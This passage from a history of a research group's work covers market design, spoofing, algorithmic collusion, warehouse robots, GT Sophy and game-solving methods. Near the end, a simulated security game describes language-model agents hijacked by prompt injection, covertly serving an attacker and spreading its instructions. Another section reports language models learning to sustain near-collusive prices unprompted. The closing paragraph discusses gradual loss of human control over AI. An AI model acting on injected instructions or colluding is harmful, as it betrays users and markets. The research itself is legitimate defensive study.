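The group's remedy was the frequent call market, which collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at one price. AuctionBot had offered the same option as a clearing setting. In an example from Duffin and Cartlidge, the three highest buying offers are 133, 130 and 112, and the three lowest selling offers are 77, 88 and 96. These three pairs all trade at 104, midway between 112 and 96. The next pair cannot trade because the buyer offers 108 and the seller wants 115. Within that interval, arriving a millisecond before a rival makes no difference, and the exchange can choose the best matches from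 all the orders it has collected.

In the simulations, surplus was highest with a clearing interval of 0.2 seconds. Call markets significantly outperformed the two exchanges with an arbitrageur at every interval tested from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, even though Wah and Wellman deliberately handicapped them by reducing the value of a trade by about 45% for every second a trader waited.

Wah said in IGERT Video Hall (2013), an online showcase for doctoral research, that she hoped the work would lead stock markets to adopt call trading. In *High frequency tactic lowers investor profits* (2013), a university press release, Wellman said that this form of arbitrage "serves no social purpose". Wah and colleagues were more cautious in their letter to the regulator. They supported call markets but said they knew too little about the costs and benefits to recommend requiring or encouraging them. They asked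 first for confirmation that exchanges could legally keep orders sealed during each interval.

That caution was justified, because the results depend heavily on how the simulated traders behave. Wah and Wellman's traders sought a profit of at most 2,000 on a security worth about 100,000. Because they sought so little profit, about 65% of trades on a single exchange involved someone who would not have traded at the price that balances supply and demand. When Duffin and Cartlidge raised the limit to 12,000 or more, splitting the market reduced surplus. When they then switched to traders that adjust their profit margins to market conditions, the arbitrageur increased surplus and call markets reduced it.

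Wah and Wellman (2016) had already dealt with part of this problem in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets* by comparing markets in equilibrium, so their results no longer depended on one assumed strategy. The arbitrageur still reduced total surplus. But all the traders used zero-intelligence strategies, and nobody has shown which result would hold if traders could also choose the adaptive strategy.

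Wah, Hurd and Wellman studied whether traders would use a call market if continuous trading remained available, by letting fast and slow traders choose between the two. According to Duffin and Cartlidge, slow traders were generally better off in the call market in equilibrium, and moved there when fast traders preyed on them. Some European trading did move to periodic auctions in 2018, but this was because a new transparency rule drove traders away from venues that hide orders.

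Studies of real trading data confirm that latency arbitrage is possible, but estimates of its scale differ. Wah estimated that opportunities in S&P 500 stocks were worth $3.03 billion in 2014, though firms may not capture all of this potential profit. A widely cited figure from 2012 put annual latency arbitrage profits at $21 billion. Another estimate put the profits of all high-frequency trading in US shares at only $1.25 billion in 2013, and a 2017 study argued that latency arbitrage was not a meaningful source of those profits. None of these estimates tests the group's main claim, that latency arbitrage destroys more value than it transfers.

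By 2016 Wah had joined IEX, a stock exchange that briefly delays incoming orders to reduce the advantage of speed. IEX still trades continuously, so it addresses the same problem differently.

### Spoofing

Xintong Wang studied spoofing, the practice of placing orders without intending to trade on them, to mislead others about supply or demand. Fake buy orders can lead other programs to predict that the price is about to rise, which lets the spoofer sell to them at a higher price. The United States outlawed the practice in 2010. In 2015 prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao, who had allegedly placed about $200 million in orders and modified or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

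Spoofing affects only traders who learn from the order book, so in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Wang and Wellman first asked whether traders would choose to learn from it. Their learning traders look at which recent orders traded to estimate the chance that an offer at each price will succeed.

Suppose a buyer values the security at 110. The buyer estimates from recent orders that a bid of 100 succeeds 6 times in 8 and a bid of 104 succeeds 9 times in 10. The expected profits are 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 and 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so the buyer bids 100. If a spoofer then places four bids at 100 that never trade, the estimated success rate at 100 falls to 6 in 12 and the expected profit to 5. The buyer now bids 104, although nothing about the security has changed.

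Wang, Hoang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2021) expanded this study in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. They used empirical game-theoretic analysis to find equilibria among seven zero-intelligence and four learning strategies. Their nine simulated markets differed in the size of the shocks to the fundamental value and the accuracy of traders' information about it. These are their results for three of the markets, each with 65 traders. Ranges and alternatives mean that a market had more than one equilibrium.

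| Shocks and information | Share of learners, no spoofing | Share of learners, spoofing | Surplus, no spoofing | Surplus, spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks, accurate information | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Medium shocks, fairly accurate information | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large shocks, accurate information | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |

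Learning from the order book usually helps the whole market, because the book combines many traders' information. When Wang and colleagues removed the learning strategies from the second market, surplus fell to 39,622. Spoofing therefore did the most damage where it led all traders to stop learning, as in one equilibrium of the third market. In most markets many traders kept learning despite spoofing, which left them open to further manipulation. Very inaccurate information produced some exceptions, including a 65-trader market where surplus was slightly higher with spoofing.

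To isolate spoofing's direct effect, the team held every trader's strategy fixed and added a spoofer. Prices rose in every market with learners. In markets with 28 traders, learners together lost 184 on average, while traders who ignored the order book gained 19. The manipulator gained much less than the learners lost. A trader who bought low and sold high earned 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without it.

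### Defences against spoofing

Spoofers are hard to detect because traders routinely cancel orders. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq. They therefore looked for ways to make spoofing less effective without having to identify it.

One measure against spoofing was for the exchange to hide the best few prices on each side of the order book. This makes fake orders less persuasive, but it also deprives honest traders who learn from the book of information. Hiding one or two price levels increased surplus in the two markets with small or medium shocks. With large shocks it did more harm than good, because the hidden orders were out of date by the time they became visible. Spoofers could try to uncover the hidden prices, but the effort and risk generally outweighed the gain.

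The other defence was for learners to ignore orders at one price level where fakes were likely. In the market with medium shocks and no spoofing, ignoring the second-best level did not measurably reduce learners' average payoff, which stayed at 655. A spoofer could respond by moving its fake orders, but this cut its profit from 356 to 312, compared with 295 for the same trading without spoofing. When traders could choose such strategies, spoofing no longer significantly reduced surplus. This defence is more attractive than hiding prices because traders can adopt it on their own.

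The original spoofer was unrealistic because it reacted instantly and its fake orders never traded by accident. Gu, Yongzhao Wang (University of Liverpool) and colleagues removed that advantage in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024). They simulated 12 learners and 12 zero-intelligence traders alongside a market maker, a dealer that continually offers to buy and sell. They varied the market maker's offers to control liquidity, or how easily others could trade.

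They also trained a spoofer with reinforcement learning, which earned more and did more harm than the earlier one. Profits in Wang's experiments were therefore small partly because the spoofing strategy was simple. In highly liquid markets, however, spoofing was much less profitable and did less damage, and spoofers behaved more like ordinary traders.

Real cases give this some support. Wang and colleagues describe a study of Korea Exchange accounts, which found that spoofers mostly targeted volatile stocks of smaller companies. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) concluded in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to trading algorithms learning to manipulate the order book, even if nobody intends them to.

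Wellman had raised that possibility years earlier. In *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) reports Wellman's concern that trading programs might discover manipulation for themselves while looking for profit. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a $200,000 grant for his project on AI threats to the financial system. The project's listed outputs by October 2016 were four talks and a workshop paper on the ethics of autonomous trading agents, written with the finance professor Uday Rajan. The profile also mentions the spoofing simulations, but the 2017 and 2021 papers acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation.

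### Collusion between pricing algorithms

Wang moved to Harvard University and then to Rutgers, where she has applied the group's methods to sellers who let algorithms set their prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that two Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. But learning this took about 1.5 million rounds, or about 43 years if prices change every 15 minutes. The two programs also had identical settings, as if their owners had coordinated in advance.

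Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether sellers could come to collude in a realistic time if each chose the algorithm that served it best. They trained 1,000 Q-learning pricing policies and sorted them into three groups: those that colluded little even with their training partners, those that colluded but were easy for a rival to exploit, and those that colluded robustly. Each seller in their game chooses a group and how fast its policy keeps learning once in use. They then paired policies that had not trained together and solved the resulting empirical games. They also scored each choice with the regret measure that Wellman's group had developed for the supply-chain tournament.

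Their collusion index is 0% when average profit is at the competitive level and 100% when it is at the monopoly level. If each seller would earn 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly, an average profit of 27 gives an index of 70%.

After 10,000 rounds, or about three months at 15 minutes a round, two sellers with equal costs reached an index of about 70% in one equilibrium. Both had chosen policies that colluded, could be exploited and kept learning quickly. In another equilibrium, where sellers randomized among several choices, the index was about 50%. It exceeded 80% for policies that had trained together, so training together increases collusion but is not necessary for it.

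Collusion largely disappeared when one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The lower-cost seller did best with a competitive policy, and its rival chose policies that were hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 75.9% with an even larger cost difference, but their sellers had to use identical algorithms, so letting sellers choose removed much of the collusion in that case. When both sellers used UCB, a learning method that favors prices that have done well or have rarely been tried, they colluded more than when both used Q-learning. But a seller using Q-learning could exploit one using UCB, so a seller might have good reason not to use UCB.

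These markets are simulated and have two sellers who know each other's costs, and the equilibria cover only the strategies tested. Luo and colleagues cite studies documenting collusive pricing in real online and fuel markets, but their experiments do not measure how common such pricing is.

They also tested language models, using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with only four possible prices and 50 rounds. Without any record of earlier play, the model usually priced competitively. They found two equilibria in which both sellers used the same single strategy, and profits in both were close to those of full collusion. The models in these equilibria were given records of earlier games, either against a robustly colluding Q-learning policy or against tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move. None of the added strategy hints included an instruction to collude. The model given the tit-for-tat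 records could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly raising its own price until some opponents followed.

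## Security, warehouse robots and learning agents, 2004 to 2026

Many security problems have the same two stages as the mechanism design in Vorobeychik's doctoral work. A defender decides how to protect a system, and an attacker studies the protection before choosing where to attack. Vorobeychik began working on these problems at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and security has been one of his main subjects since.

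### Defenders who move first

Economists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, model. The defender commits to a plan, usually a partly random one, and the attacker learns the plan and picks the best response.

Suppose one guard has to protect two buildings. If an attack on building A succeeds, the attacker gains 8 and the defender loses 10. If an attack on building B succeeds, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 2. An attack fails if the guard is there, and then neither side gains or loses anything. The attacker can learn how often the guard is at each building, but not where the guard will be on a given day.

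| Share of days at A | Attacker's expected gain from A | Attacker's expected gain from B | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 | 2.4 | A | 4.0 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 2.8 | B | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.0 | B | 2.0 |

The defender does best by guarding A slightly more than two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to send the attacker to B. If both sides had to choose at once, the defender would lose 1.67 on average in the Nash equilibrium, so the defender benefits here when the attacker knows the odds. But the plan depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If A were worth 10 to the attacker, guarding it 70% of the time would still send the attacker there, and the defender would lose 3 on average.

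The model also fits programs that classify files as safe or malicious. The defender trains and deploys the program, and attackers then alter their malware until the program classifies it as safe. In 2019 Liang Tong, Vorobeychik and colleagues studied this with detectors for malicious PDF files. Researchers often simulate such attacks by changing the list of features that describes a file to the detector. This is quick, but the altered list may describe a file that no longer does harm or could not exist.

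Tong's team therefore tested whether detectors trained against these simplified attacks could withstand attackers who altered real files and kept the malware working. The training helped detectors that examined a file's content much more than those that examined its structure. Both kinds improved when the simulated attacker could not change the features the malware needed to work.

Wellman's group also studied security. In 2015 Achintya Prakash and Wellman applied empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) to moving-target defence, in which a defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In their game, each probe of a server raised the attacker's chance of taking it over. The defender could reset the server, which erased the attacker's progress but took the server offline for a while.

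The defender's heuristic strategies included resetting servers at regular intervals or after a certain number of probes. The value of moving-target defence depended heavily on whether the defender could detect probes and on each side's goals. A defender who mainly wants to keep servers running, for instance, loses more from each reset than one who mainly wants to keep intruders out.

### Kiva's warehouse robots

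Wurman went to work on warehouse robots, a problem that involved no opponents. Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, built robots that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the products for an order. In a conventional warehouse, workers walk or drive to the shelves, or stand beside conveyors and sorting machines that take months to install.

In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008) describe the software as agents that send each other messages. Each robot and each station where a worker stands has an agent. A central program called the Job Manager receives customers' orders and decides which robots, shelves and stations will fill them.

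Each agent has only the information it needs for its own job. To have a robot bring a set of shelves to a station, the Job Manager tells the station's agent to request them. The station's agent does not need the shelves' location, because the robot looks it up and plans its own route. The robot plans with A*, a standard search method that always extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered so far and estimated distance left.

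The Job Manager makes each decision as it comes up, using heuristics that estimate the cost to the warehouse's owner. It could in principle search for the best plan for the whole warehouse, but there may be tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins, new orders arrive all day, and people work at unpredictable speeds. The Job Manager tends to send an order to a station that is already filling similar ones, because a worker can then take several items from the same shelves. When it chooses which shelves to fetch, it weighs their distance against how many of the needed products they hold. Shelves with popular products return to spots near the stations, and shelves with slow sellers go to the back of the room.

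Kiva ran a three-month trial for the office supply company Staples in 2005 and installed a permanent system in a Staples warehouse in Pennsylvania in the summer of 2006. The system started with 30 robots and five stations, grew to well over 150 robots, and came to handle half of the warehouse's output. Workers using it filled orders at more than twice the rate of those using the old conveyors. These figures come from Kiva's own staff, but Staples kept buying robots and opened a second site near Denver in 2007, which is better evidence that the system worked than a trial alone. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012.

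Very little of this came from Wurman's research on markets. The robots did not bid for jobs, and the Job Manager did not use prices. Wurman and colleagues describe many of the system's techniques as textbook implementations of well-known algorithms. They associate economic methods mainly with settings where agents have conflicting interests, but they call Kiva's system cooperative, and all of its agents worked for one owner.

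Wellman's WALRAS had used prices to divide resources among programs that one designer controlled. So Kiva could have tried the same approach, but a central manager with good rules of thumb was enough. Wurman still offered the problem to researchers who preferred markets. In 2006, at a workshop on auctions for coordinating robots, he and two colleagues presented AlphabetSoup, a free simulated warehouse where robots fetch letter tiles to build words.

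### Teaching a program to race

At Sony AI, Wurman and a large team built Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a program that races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, where other drivers' interests again mattered. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the program. Thomas Walsh, one of the paper's co-authors, is not the William Walsh who worked on AuctionBot.

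GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning on 10 to 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 cars at once. One neural network chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake ten times a second, while another estimated the future rewards of each choice. The program earned points for progress around the track and lost points for leaving it, hitting walls or losing grip. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the team's data. It then trained for at least nine more days to cut a few tenths of a second from its lap times.

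When GT Sophy was rewarded only for progress, it learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk a collision. The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on other cars and a matching penalty for losing it.

Programs for games such as backgammon and Go have become very strong by playing against copies of themselves. This method worked badly for the racing program GT Sophy because its copies drove too precisely. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second early. A program that has raced only its copies has not learned to allow for this, so it hits the car in front and is penalized for the other driver's mistake. This problem does not arise in Go, where a player is never penalized for an opponent's poor move.

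The team therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. A version trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

The program needed more help with some skills because its chances to practise them depended on what opponents did. To use another car's slipstream to pass, a driver has to be close behind it on a long straight, which may not happen at all in a race. If the car in front always keeps right, the program learns to pass only on the left. With advice from a retired competitive player, the team set up situations for practising such skills and varied the positions of the cars.

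Sportsmanship was harder to turn into a reward. Human judges, called stewards, decide who is to blame for a collision, and their rules are vague. The game's data showed GT Sophy that cars had touched, but not whose fault it was. The team tried to write rules that assigned blame, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting driving much too aggressive. The team then penalized GT Sophy for every collision it was involved in, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for collisions that stewards would probably consider unacceptable.

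This made GT Sophy more cautious than the actual rules required, but still not faultless. Four copies raced as a team against four of the world's best players in July 2021 and lost 70 to 86. They won the October rematch 104 to 52, but received two penalties for excessive contact on the last track, while the human team received one. Between the two events, the engineers enlarged the network, improved the training and the set of opponents, and adjusted some rewards, so the scores alone don't show which change mattered most. Wurman and colleagues also acknowledge strategic weaknesses, such as GT Sophy's tendency to pass at the first opportunity, even when this left its opponent room to pass it back.

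Sony made GT Sophy available to ordinary players of Gran Turismo 7 for a limited period in early 2023 and made it a regular feature that November.

### Choosing opponents by solving a game

GT Sophy's engineers chose its training opponents by judgment and experiment, whereas policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, chooses them by solving a game. In each round, PSRO solves the current empirical game, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new strategy for each player against the other players' strategies in that solution. It adds the new strategies to the game and simulates the combinations they create. It stops when no newly trained strategy does better than the current solution.

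Rock-paper-scissors shows why it helps that PSRO keeps its old strategies. An agent trained only against its latest version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without end. If PSRO starts with rock, it adds paper, and the equilibrium of the two-strategy game is to play paper. It then adds scissors, the best response to paper. With all three in the game, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy can beat it.

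PSRO generalizes the cycle that Schvartzman and Wellman ran in 2009 and lets the analyst choose how to solve the game in each round. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) treats PSRO as a form of EGTA. PSRO also resembles the older double oracle method, which expands each player's set of strategies with best responses to the current equilibrium, so Michigan was one of several sources for the idea.

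Vorobeychik has since applied PSRO to network security. In Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, neither side sees the other's plan in advance, so the goal is a Nash equilibrium rather than the best commitment for a leader. Most of the computation goes into simulations. With 14 strategies on each side, there are 196 pairs of strategies, and estimating each pair's payoffs requires running the whole simulated network several times. Lanier and colleagues simulate only the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and use a learned model to predict the payoffs for the rest.

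The usual guarantee for an estimated game allows regret of up to twice the largest error in any payoff, so it doesn't help here, where many of the predicted payoffs may be far off. Lanier and colleagues proved a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the opponent uses the corresponding strategy. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the attacker uses tactic 1 90% of the time, tactic 2 10% of the time and tactic 3 never. For the defender's worst-estimated strategy, the errors against these tactics are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.8. The old bound on the defender's regret is 1.6, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014, so the new bound is 0.028.

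The savings depend on how many strategies the equilibrium uses. In one test game with 21 strategies a side, each player's equilibrium mix used two, and only 80 of the 441 strategy pairs could affect either player's regret. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide soldiers among battlefields, each player's mix used 12, and 360 pairs could affect regret. The table gives the average regret after 12 rounds of PSRO. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman introduced minimum-regret-first search in 2008.

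| Method | Simulation runs | Regret, first game | Regret, Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Pairs chosen at random | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every pair | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The new method clearly outperformed the other two on the same budget. In the first game it also did about as well as simulating everything, but in Colonel Blotto, simulating everything improved the results enough to justify the extra computation. When the set of strategies was fixed, the older search still did better at low budgets because the new method had no earlier rounds to learn from.

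The team also built a game about networks of language-model agents. The attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent may then work for the attacker while still completing its proper task, and it can pass the instructions on to other agents. The defender gets unreliable warning signs and can inspect, re-instruct, reset or isolate an agent. Because the attacker cannot see resets, it must probe to learn which agents it still controls, much as in Prakash and Wellman's game.

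In one test, the team already had payoffs for six strategies on each side and added a seventh to each, which left 13 pairs to simulate. Their method reached its lowest regret after simulating one pair, while a version that picked pairs at random needed four. The test measures how few simulations the method needs to solve a game with seven strategies a side. It gives little indication of how well the defender's strategy would protect a real network against an attacker with other tactics.

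### Beliefs and threats

Wellman's group has been studying which kind of solution PSRO should train new strategies against. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose a shop threatens a price war if a rival opens next door. If the rival stays away, the shop earns 5 and the rival 0. If the rival opens, each loses 1 in a price war or earns 2 by sharing the market. In one Nash equilibrium, the rival believes the threat and stays away. But if the rival did open, the shop would do better to share the market than to start a price war.

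A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats, even when players cannot see everything that has happened. It specifies what each player believes and does at each decision. Every action must be best given those beliefs, including at points that the players never reach in equilibrium. The beliefs must follow from the players' strategies by the rules of probability wherever possible, and must meet a consistency condition elsewhere.

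Konicki and colleagues developed an algorithm for finding these equilibria in two-player games. It adapts counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which a program plays a game repeatedly and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. Their version also updates the players' beliefs after every round. They proved that it converges in zero-sum games. For other games they relied on experiments with about 2,000 empirical games. Payoffs in these games were around 10, and the most a player could gain by changing one decision averaged about 0.01.

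They then used these equilibria in PSRO. In a variant of the card game Goofspiel, training against them mostly led to better empirical games than training against ordinary Nash equilibria, though with only five trials per setting. In a bargaining game, neither approach was clearly better over 25 trials. Konicki and colleagues suggest that beliefs mattered less there because the players' hidden information often came out early. If so, the extra computation is worthwhile mainly in games where players stay uncertain about earlier moves.

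The group is now also interested in AI safety. One of Wellman's current doctoral students has one project that combines it with computational game theory and another on the design of financial markets.

### A graduate's view of AI risk

Daniel Reeves worked at Yahoo Research after Michigan, then co-founded Beeminder, a service that charges users when they miss their goals. He also writes *AGI Friday*, a newsletter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the broad abilities of a human.

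Reeves is unsure when AGI will arrive. In *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, from April 2025, Reeves reported that an OpenAI model had mastered Reeves's own set of geometry puzzles. Six months earlier, failures on such puzzles had seemed central to the claim that AGI was a long way off. Reeves concluded that AGI "may still be a relatively long way off (or not)".

*Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, from later that year, responds to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had called it an open question what people will direct superintelligence towards. Reeves added that people might not be able to direct it at all. Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence, which Reeves thought sounded dangerous even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Zuckerberg contrasted this plan with one in which AI automates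 all valuable work. Reeves rejected the contrast, arguing that people with their own superintelligence would use it to automate their work anyway.

In discussions with readers, Reeves has said the risk of disaster is plausibly well above 10% if AGI comes soon. One reader objected that shortages of energy, money and equipment would slow AI's growth, giving people time to notice dangers and respond. Reeves replied that a slow loss of control could be just as bad. As AI came to run more of the economy, shutting it down would become harder and more costly, and people might not notice when it had become impossible.
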